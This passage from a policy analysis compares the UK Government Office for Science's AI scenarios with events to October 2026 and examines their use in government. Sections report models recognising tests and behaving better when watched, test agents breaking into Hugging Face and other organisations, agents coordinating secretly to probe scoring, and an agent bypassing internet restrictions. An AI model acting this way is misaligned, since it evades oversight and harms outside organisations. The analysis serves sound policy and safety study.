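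GO-Science came close to this when it wrote that AI might undermine a social contract in which people contribute labour in exchange for resources. But it didn't cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it left out the main political step, in which a state that no longer needs its citizens' work stops listening to them. It cited the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 for the idea that people could lose control by handing over decisions. That report distinguished this "passive" loss of control from cases in which AI actively resists. Christiano, and later Hendrycks and colleagues, had already warned of gradual dependence on AI.

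The risk was already known, but how the government treated it changed. GO-Science's 2023 overreliance route ended with systems that failed, whereas in Transformation Economy people lose influence to systems that work well.

In Transformation Economy, unemployed people spend less, which hurts growth. Unemployment is even higher in Take-Off, but the economy grows rapidly because rich people spend freely and companies invest. GO-Science attributed much of the difference to profits leaving Britain. But the leading companies are American in Take-Off too, and GO-Science didn't explain why so much more of the money would stay in Britain in that scenario.

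### Countries that buy their AI

The most distinctive parts of the new scenarios concern Britain's position. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its profits belong to an American company. The Government Office for Science considered three ways this kind of dependence could hurt a country.

One change is that allies may have to wait for the best systems. In Take-Off, the US government uses them first, the Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more, which leaves it around six months behind. If AI's abilities double every seven months, the best system is about 1.8 times as capable as one from six months earlier (2^(6/7)). If they double every month during a take-off, it is 64 times as capable (2⁶). Capability isn't really a single quantity, but the calculation shows why a delay that hardly matters in Slow Burn could decide a cyberwar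 in Take-Off.

*AI 2027* briefly describes a similar idea. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has agreed to share its models with Britain's AISI before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outside customers, so the British government knows nothing about the systems the company uses internally. In a real precedent, British scientists helped to build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that stopped America from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. GO-Science added a middle position between partner and outsider, in which an ally gets the technology late and in a weaker form.

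Another danger is that money leaves the country. The Government Office for Science had listed higher tax revenues as an opportunity in its 2023 jobs scenario. In Transformation Economy, revenue from taxes on wages falls while welfare spending rises, and profits go to the American companies that supply the AI. High energy prices and planning rules also push British firms to rent computing power from the rest of Europe.

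How much this costs the Treasury depends on the price of AI. Suppose an accountant earns £50,000 and pays £10,000 of it in tax and national insurance. Her employer replaces her with an American service that costs £10,000 a year, so the employer's profit rises by £40,000. Corporation tax at 25 per cent brings in £10,000, so the Treasury breaks even, not counting any benefits it pays her. If the service costs £40,000, most of the saved salary goes to the supplier, the employer's profit rises by only £10,000, and the Treasury collects £2,500.

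In the scenario, GO-Science wrote that an AI worker would be substantially cheaper than a person, which is in some tension with its claim that profits would largely go overseas. If AI is cheap, British employers or their customers should keep most of the saving. The claim about profits is more plausible if foreign companies use AI to take over whole markets, such as accountancy, rather than just selling it to British firms. GO-Science was more careful in a table of economic assumptions, where it wrote that the cost of access would "partially offset" British firms' gains.

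Economists and investors had already written about the general problem. In 2017 Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, warned in the *New York Times* that most countries would not be able to tax very profitable AI companies to support their unemployed, and might become economically dependent on the United States or China. In 2021 Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined how AI could make poor countries poorer. Korinek later advised on both sets of British scenarios. Britain has taxed the revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces since 2020, because ministers thought these companies paid too little tax on the value they gained from British users.

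The third problem is political pressure from whoever supplies the technology. In Transformation Economy, access to the best systems sometimes depends on a country's foreign policy. In Open Frontier, countries rely less on the United States, but Chinese systems set the standards in most regions, and Western rules have little effect on them. An open-weight model therefore offers only partial independence. A country can keep running a copy it has downloaded, but may still depend on China for the next version, repairs and chips.

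Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had described such pressure in general terms in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), using examples such as international payments to show how states that control the central points of a network can watch other countries or cut them off. The British scenarios apply this to AI and connect it with jobs and taxes. A government that has lost tax revenue to a foreign supplier would find it harder to build an alternative, and might hesitate to regulate the supplier for fear of losing access.

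The risks all appear in earlier sources, but together they make up a policy problem that most safety research on rogue systems doesn't cover, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI could leave Britain poorer and less able to make its own decisions.

### Slow progress, then a jump

The Government Office for Science also improved its account of what happens if AI progress slows. It added a warning to its Slow Burn outlook that a breakthrough could surprise institutions after years of modest progress. The "computing overhang" that Muehlhauser and Salamon described is one way this could happen.

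Slow Burn also reverses an assumption in AI Disappoints, where safety researchers made breakthroughs during the slowdown. In Slow Burn, falling investment has constrained their work. This seems at least as plausible, because many of them work for AI companies, which have less money to spend after share prices fall. A slowdown would then leave more time for safety research but fewer people to do it.

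Low adoption could make the surprise more or less harmful. Organisations that have kept AI at a distance would have little experience of managing it, but they would also have connected fewer power stations and payment systems to it, so a dangerous new system could take over less. GO-Science allowed for both outcomes, writing that organisations might have more time to prepare or be caught off guard. But it put this warning in the outlook to 2040, after the scenario ends, so an official who tests a plan only against the world of 2030 will see a fairly safe future and miss the jump.

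## How do the UK scenarios compare with what has happened since?

The 2023 scenarios included most of the developments that mattered by early October 2026, but GO-Science often placed them too late or attributed them to the wrong people. The scenarios did not include the most alarming events of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while the agents' developers were testing them.

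GO-Science gave these scenarios no probabilities, so they can't be scored as forecasts. The intelligence-based paper for the same summit did give probabilities. It is fairer to ask whether the set of scenarios included the developments that came to matter, when it had them happening, and what every scenario left out.

A match between a scenario and later events proves little by itself, because the five scenarios had capability scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and almost any rate of progress would have resembled one of them. A match means more if GO-Science gave a date or explained how something would happen. Events that came early are easier to judge than events that haven't happened, because the scenarios run to 2030 and those events could still occur.

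| Development | Where GO-Science put it in 2023 | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that plan and finish long tasks | Late 2020s, from open-source developers | Here, mostly from large companies |
| AI that recognises tests | Near 2030 | Researchers measured it in 2025 |
| Agents that hijack data and computers | Late 2020s, after release | Agents broke into outside systems during tests |
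| Open models at the front | Two of the five stories | Still behind |
| A chip shortage caused by conflict | 2025 | Has not happened |
| Investors leave AI | 2025 | Investment rose sharply |
| Job losses in exposed sectors | By 2030 | Clearest among young workers |
| Close international cooperation | None of the stories | A US–China channel for AI incidents |

### Who built the agents

In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, open-source developers build highly capable agents in the late 2020s. When GO-Science wrote the scenario, agents could do only fairly basic tasks. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached tasks of 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

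An agent that succeeds at such tasks only half the time still needs supervision. In September 2026 Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents in the GO-Science scenario need less help. If "late 2020s" starts in 2026, GO-Science's date was only slightly late.

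It was further off about who would build them. Large companies did, as most of the experts it consulted would have expected.

Open models are still behind closed ones. In late September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 on its index of general ability. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of two other Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). This gap of about 12 points does not translate directly into months. In June the Government Office for Science quoted a lag of about three months, but that was an average based on 2025 data.

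The experts, or the office staff who summarised their views, seem to have paid less attention to China. The October 2023 paper named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as leading developers and suggested that Amazon and Apple might join them. All six are American or belong to American companies. The "Wild West" scenario did better on this point, since in it authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models.

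### Models that recognise a test

In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, evaluators near 2030 can't tell whether a system is behaving well only because it knows they are watching. The first widely reported sign of this problem came in March 2024, five months after GO-Science published the scenario. Anthropic staff had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a large set of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus about it. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there as a test.

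Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

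Recognising a test matters most if it changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly. Its rate of doing so in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

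The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. This is less serious than the fear in Knife Edge, because a model can notice a test without using that knowledge to hide a dangerous ability. But it already makes test results harder for evaluators to interpret, a problem that GO-Science placed several years later. Safety researchers had described the problem well before 2023, and GO-Science repeated their idea accurately but dated it too late.

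### When the test is the accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and in August it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR investigated separately and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

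On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents went back to April, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

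An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that this behaviour may become more common as models improve. The institute put an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison of two models is not enough to establish a trend, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

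Unpredictable Advanced AI is the closest match in the 2023 set. Its agents hijack data and other people's computers to finish a task, which describes the behaviour in July quite well. But the scenario's agents are open-source tools that anyone can download, while the agents in July belonged to a large company that thought it had contained them.

None of the five scenarios in the October 2023 paper involves a system that does harm during its developer's tests. In Knife Edge, the tests might miss something, but in a service the company is already selling. The Government Office for Science treated tests as protection, and asked in its full report whether rigorous evaluation could become a condition of release. A law requiring this would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an evaluation.

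The October paper's list of possible safeguards addressed this point better than its scenarios did. GO-Science suggested assessments of containment, limits on the tools a model can use, and transparency "from development through to deployment", any of which could apply before release.

The June 2026 scenarios came closer to what has happened since. In Open Frontier, AI systems escape control, but only after their operators have put them to work. In Take-Off, the danger begins before public release, because the leading system acquires hidden goals in training and the US government uses it first. But the system already controls critical services by then, and the harm doesn't come from a test accident.

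The Government Office for Science published these scenarios less than four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and before Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents. But the office's annex cited experiments in which models tried to alter their surroundings to earn a higher reward, so the office could have written a story about a test going wrong without knowing that one soon would.

In 2016, *The AGI Containment Problem*, by the safety researchers James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, warned that testing a highly capable AI might be unsafe in itself, because the system could have reasons to tamper with the test environment or copy itself onto the internet. This applies particularly to hacking tests, in which testers have to give the model tools and a target, and may also switch off its safeguards. GO-Science told officials that a model might deceive its testers, but its stories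 left out the possibility of the test itself causing harm.

### AI that does AI research

In 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote about self-improvement as though a system either had it or didn't. It mentioned some smaller steps, such as AI that produces training data, but said it was unclear how self-improvement might emerge. It treated a rapid rise to superintelligence as a wildcard. None of the scenarios in its October paper shows AI gradually taking over the ordinary work of an AI company.

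Tom Davidson had modelled that gradual process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in June 2023, while GO-Science was doing its research. In his model, AI first automates part of AI research. This speeds up the research and produces better AI, which automates more of the work. His central estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20 per cent of the world's mental work to AI that could do all of it.

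By June 2026, the Government Office for Science's capability trajectories included gradual automation of AI research. In the slowest trajectory, AI speeds up this research by 2030 without fully automating it, and in the middle one, AI automates a large part of the work.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that even the slowest UK trajectory, in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030, is already cautious. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

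If that share followed an ordinary S-shaped curve, its odds would have risen from about 0.01 to 0.35 in six months, and it would pass 50 per cent before the end of 2026. That would probably count as the "large part" that GO-Science placed in 2030. But two data points are very weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made the more modest claim that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still setting the priorities. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

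An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. A company may therefore automate most of its programming long before AI can do good research. The Government Office for Science made a similar distinction in its annex, writing that full automation would probably require original insight.

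### Shortages, money and jobs

The two shortages in the 2023 scenarios have not stopped progress. No conflict cut off the supply of advanced chips in 2025. The chip designer Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026, 106 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Revenue can also rise when chips are scarce and expensive, so this doesn't show that buyers got all the chips they wanted.

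In 2023, GO-Science quoted an estimate that good language data might run out by 2026. The datasets for leading language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year, but in June 2026 GO-Science gave a later date, writing that public text by human authors might run out before 2030. Companies had meanwhile found other ways to improve their models, such as training them to reason through problems, which needs less human text.

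AI Disappoints, in which investors leave in 2025, has turned out to be the least accurate scenario on investment. The full report from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) quoted an estimate that worldwide spending on AI systems would exceed $300 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026…* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77 per cent. The two figures measure different things, and some of the $725 billion has nothing to do with AI, but both point to a boom. A crash could still come before 2030, and two of GO-Science's new scenarios include one in 2028.

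The scenarios' record on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States in August 2026, but found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. GO-Science's scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce describes wider losses and does not single out young workers. GO-Science did single them out in 2026, after studies of entry-level work had appeared, with Transformation Economy, a scenario in which junior recruitment collapses in many sectors.

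Slow adoption may explain why the wider losses have not occurred. The Government Office for Science reported that about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

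### Governments talk, and a company stops

International cooperation has stayed within the low range that GO-Science chose in 2023. Britain and the United States declined to sign the joint declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is much less than the shared safety standards in Augmented Growth. In that scenario, accidents and attacks frighten governments into cooperating. The 2026 agreement also came after that summer's incidents, though this doesn't show that the incidents caused it.

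The October 2023 scenarios also did not include a developer that stopped work because of concerns about its own model. OpenAI did this more than once in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

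Officials could not use either set of scenarios to test what a government should do during a voluntary pause, such as who should check that the company has fixed the problem before it starts again. In the stories, companies slow down because they lack chips, data or accuracy. In Take-Off, competition leads developers to dismiss safety concerns. The closest idea to a voluntary pause in the full 2023 report is a wildcard in which companies make their products safer for fear of damage to their reputation, while using patents to keep competitors out.

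### Where the misses came from

Most of the errors in timing arose because the scenarios were written in 2023, when agents were still crude and nobody had properly measured whether models could recognise a test. GO-Science warned that parts of the scenarios might soon be out of date. But the team placed the chip shortage and the investors' retreat in 2025 because each story needed turning points that year, and never claimed they were likely.

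The list of leading developers is probably narrow because many of the experts came from Google DeepMind and other technology companies. The experts may also have assumed that competition would prevent any company from pausing. GO-Science's rule against new government policy does not explain why the scenarios left out a pause by a company, because the rule did not cover companies, and the report mentioned the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause.

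The method explains more of the difference between the scenarios and later events. The team chose the scenarios partly for variety, and it had open-source developers make the breakthrough in agents, although most experts expected otherwise. It also divided self-improvement into only two possibilities, which left no obvious place for a company in which AI does a quarter of the research.

The method is also the most likely reason that the scenarios include no laboratory accident. Both teams built their stories around who can get hold of AI, how people use it and what it does to Britain, and those questions mostly arise after a system has left the laboratory. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, since Avin and Ho, who advised GO-Science in 2023, had co-written a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, and staff from the AI Security Institute, which tests models, helped to write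 the 2026 set. A future team could correct the omission by asking whether each risk could occur during training, testing or a company's own use of a model, as well as after release.

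## Did governments use the scenarios?

British officials read the scenarios and worked through them in exercises, but GO-Science has not named a decision that changed because of them. An agenda or notes can show that an exercise took place. To show that a decision changed, a department would have to say what it planned before and after the exercise, and which scenario made the difference.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that its 2023 scenarios had been "used widely across government", including to test policies. It didn't say which departments used them or which policies they tested. Departments joined workshops to help write the new set, but that isn't evidence that they had used the old one.

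### Permanent secretaries, peers and regulators

The earliest exercise on public record took place on 24 November 2023. Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, described it four days later in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023). Her team had split some permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, into three groups and shown them the five scenarios. She thought the "Wild West" scenario had probably challenged them most. One person was happy to let the market sort it out, while another thought regulators would have to design AIs to regulate the AIs. McLean said this was "not a proper experiment" and that she hoped to use the scenarios across Whitehall in the coming year.

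Senior officials used the scenarios early. They had access to the full report during the 18-month delay before it was published.

There is less evidence from outside GO-Science. The House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI controllable. Its briefing cited GO-Science's October 2023 paper in three notes, all on loss of control and none on the scenarios, and cited the International AI Safety Report in ten. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), doesn't mention the scenarios, though she had little reason to mention them in a short letter about one incident.

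Regulators and local government have also been writing their own scenarios. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, set out four scenarios for AI agents in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority published three for finance up to 2030 in June, including "synthetic (in)security", according to Mondaq. Both regulators belong to the DRCF, a forum whose foresight paper, *The future of agentic AI*, drew on its own call for views. *Speculating into the future by design* describes work by LOTI, a London local government body, with the Royal College of Art on scenarios that run to 2035.

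GO-Science wanted its scenarios to be a "shared baseline". Any of these teams may have read them before writing their own, but a regulator that publishes separate scenarios is using GO-Science's as background reading at most.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which helped to write the 2026 set, also paid for a study that used different scenarios. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio, 2026) projected that jobs directly involving AI would rise from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million in 2035, or by about a third every year. It started from Working Futures, an older set with employment figures for hundreds of occupations. This was a sensible choice because GO-Science's scenarios contain no such figures.

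However, they rejected the Working Futures scenario in which automation only destroys jobs, and built on the one they found most plausible. This is a reasonable way to make a projection, but it is nearly the opposite of a stress test. A minister who used the projection to plan training courses would have no figures for a future like "AI Disrupts the Workforce".

### Three exercises and one policy

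Backcasting is one of three ways GO-Science recommends using its scenarios. Officials describe the 2030 they want and work backwards to today, separating the steps they control from those they can only influence. The result depends a lot on who describes the future. McLean told the peers that AI Disappoints was her least favourite scenario because everyone would have to go back to spreadsheets and Google, but the 32 members of the public who discussed the same five scenarios liked it best.

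In the exercise on shocks, officials imagine that a policy fails, a trend stops or something unexpected happens. The office's examples are safety checks that fail because nobody can test a general system in every use, big technology companies that fall behind permanently, and worldwide agreement on safety standards. Such an agreement would be good news, but it could still upset a plan, for example if Britain had just spent heavily on a testing regime that no other country recognised.

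In a stress test, officials take a draft policy and ask what in each scenario would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Suppose a draft law on incident reporting, one of the subjects Onwurah raised, requires any company that develops a leading model to tell the AI Security Institute within 72 hours if the model escapes its restrictions. The results below are an illustration using the 2026 scenarios and did not come from the office.

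| Scenario | What happens to the rule | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few serious reports arrive, and ministers cut the team that reads them | Have the team study minor faults too |
| Open Frontier | A small firm loses control of a Chinese open-weight model, and the developer never hears of it | Extend the duty to whoever runs the model |
| Augmented Growth | The rule works, but each ally sees only its own reports | Share reports with allies |
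| Transformation Economy | Britain depends on two American suppliers and is reluctant to fine them | Extend the duty to British customers |
| Take-Off | The system hides what it does, so the company has little to report | Require logs and reports of near misses |

Placing a duty on the people who run a model, as well as those who develop it, helps in both Open Frontier and Transformation Economy. An official could add it to the draft the same afternoon. Near-miss reports are the most useful addition for Take-Off, where each warning sign looks isolated, because someone with all the reports might notice a pattern. They might still fail against a system that deceives people skilfully.

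The exercise can't show how much any repair is worth, because nobody has estimated how likely the scenarios are. It also misses problems the scenarios leave out. For example, none of the five scenarios would prompt an official to ask whether the duty applies while a company is still testing a model, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the health department did

GO-Science described only one department's work in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). GO-Science published the account, but two DHSC officials supplied it, so it comes from a user of the scenarios. It is poor evidence that the 2023 scenarios were widely used, because the three scenarios DHSC chose have the names of those in the 2026 set.

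In its first phase, the department kept GO-Science's framework but stopped treating capability as uncertain. It assumed highly capable AI and asked how the British health system would deploy it, govern it and benefit from it. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a meaning for health and care:

- Access became a question of whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale, and whom it would then depend on.
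- Security became a question of whether governance can manage risk without making Britain less competitive.
- Adoption covered how deeply AI enters the system, and whether that builds British capability or locks the system into one company's platform.
- Global cooperation covered whether Britain builds its AI or buys it, and how much say it has over international standards.

Labour displacement, the sixth uncertainty, isn't on the list, though the department looked at the workforce later.

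In the second phase, the team chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. It examined all three for readiness, value, sovereignty and competitiveness, then for their effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. In the third phase, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats they held for health and care. Staff anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and used them to improve the scenarios.

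The adaptation added specifics that GO-Science had deliberately left out. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* had warned that its first set of scenarios might not suit every AI policy question as written. A general story about profits going overseas is little help to someone buying software for hospitals, who needs to decide whether to build or buy it and whether they could leave the supplier later. The fixed list of effects also made it harder to forget social care, which tends to get less attention than hospitals.

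The choice of scenarios left out two futures that matter to the health service. Without Slow Burn, nobody has to ask what happens if a hospital reorganises its clinics around AI that never becomes reliable enough, or that patients won't accept. This is close to the future McLean liked least. Without Open Frontier, the choice between building and buying omits a third option, downloading an open-weight model and adapting it. Open Frontier is also the scenario in which cyberattacks outpace defences, a threat the health service already faces. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

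DHSC's new meaning of security may be a bigger loss. In GO-Science's version, security means whether AI stays under human control and how much harm people do with it, while in DHSC's it means whether the rules are strict enough without being too strict. DHSC's version works for Augmented Growth, but in Take-Off the hospital's AI system might be hiding its goals, and balancing regulation against competitiveness wouldn't help a doctor decide whether to trust it. The interviews may have covered this, since they included questions about threats.

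DHSC meant to test its current strategies and find actions that work in several futures. But the account names no strategy that the department tested, no weakness it found and no policy it changed. The account ends after the interviews have improved the scenarios, perhaps because GO-Science wanted an example of method or because the department had not finished. The case shows a careful exercise, which supports the second of the three claims but not the third.

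### Did the risks reach registers, institutes or laws?

Some of the risks in the scenarios appear in later government work, but other causes explain this better. The AI Security Institute has one team on alignment and another on control, which designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, for example by having people check behaviour that a second AI has flagged. Both teams' work would be useful in the Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scenario. But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, the same month the Government Office for Science began its research. By that September, the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was giving evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee. The control team's approach draws more on the work of Redwood Research, an American safety organisation that published an influential paper on AI control in December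 2023, than on the scenarios.

The timing is similar for risk registers. The public National Risk Register of August 2023 already listed AI as a long-term risk and mentioned disinformation. The government's white paper of March 2023 had also proposed a central team to monitor AI risks, and the science department set one up that autumn. McLean told the peers that she believed the officials responsible for national resilience had drawn up the register of risks from language models. She said her own office's scenarios were "not particularly about safety".

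The UK has no frontier AI law that the scenarios could have influenced. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The Lords Library reported that no bill had appeared by January 2026, and the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed none. The promise fits poorly with the "Wild West" scenario, in which the trouble comes from far more than a handful of companies. If ministers had tested the promise against that scenario and changed it, that would be good evidence of influence, but they haven't published a draft bill to compare with the manifesto.

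### Is it worth restating known risks?

A risk that researchers have long known about may be new to the official who controls the budget, and she may be reluctant to raise it. If she warns colleagues about AI that escapes human control, she risks not being taken seriously. She is safer if she can quote the Chief Scientific Adviser. The January 2026 debate shows how a senior source can make the subject easier to raise. Researchers had discussed loss of control for decades, but Lord Fairfax based his question on one cautious passage in a speech by the head of MI5, who promised to choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering". The speech gave the subject the authority of his position but added no new argument.

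Shared terms help too. When the UK Government published the Bletchley papers, it called a shared understanding of the risks essential to getting the benefits. Within government, if the health department plans for AI that can do most office work and the Treasury plans for AI that can't, their budgets will be inconsistent, and neither may notice. A common set of scenarios at least lets them see which future each has assumed.

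Working through the scenarios may also improve officials' decisions in a way that reading them doesn't. In a 2013 experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded. Senior officials may respond differently from students, but the result is a reason to value the exercise even when every risk in it is familiar.

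However, officials may weaken a claim as they repeat it. McLean called the GO-Science paper "honest brokerage" and the main discussion paper a call to arms. Reporting that experts disagree doesn't weaken a claim if they do disagree, and City AM still put the existential threat in its headline. The health department's version of security is a better example for the critics. The idea of uncontrollable AI passed from researchers to GO-Science, and by the time it reached the department it had become a question about governance and competitiveness. At each step, the idea became more relevant to its readers' jobs and further removed from the original danger.

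A restatement only has to arrive before its reader makes a decision. The delay therefore mattered less to the permanent secretaries, who had their restatement within a month of the Bletchley summit, than to people outside government, who could have used the full report to question ministers.

The most serious objection is that a government can publish a report on a risk instead of dealing with it. In 2023 the UK Government concluded from its own survey of the risks that more research was needed. That November, peers asked McLean whether Britain had warning indicators for the catastrophic risks, as it has for pandemics. She said it couldn't yet, because nobody could describe the steps leading to such a catastrophe the way she could describe how one case of swine flu might become a pandemic. She expected the new institute to work on this. In its 2026 guidance, GO-Science still asked policy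 teams to work out for themselves what to measure to tell which future was approaching.

The scenarios don't seem to have hurried anyone into passing an AI law, though it would be unfair to blame them for its absence. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed a short AI bill because they wanted a more comprehensive one, and by that December Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, preferred to act in specific areas. In June 2026 GO-Science wrote that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention", in a document whose first page says that it is not a statement of policy.
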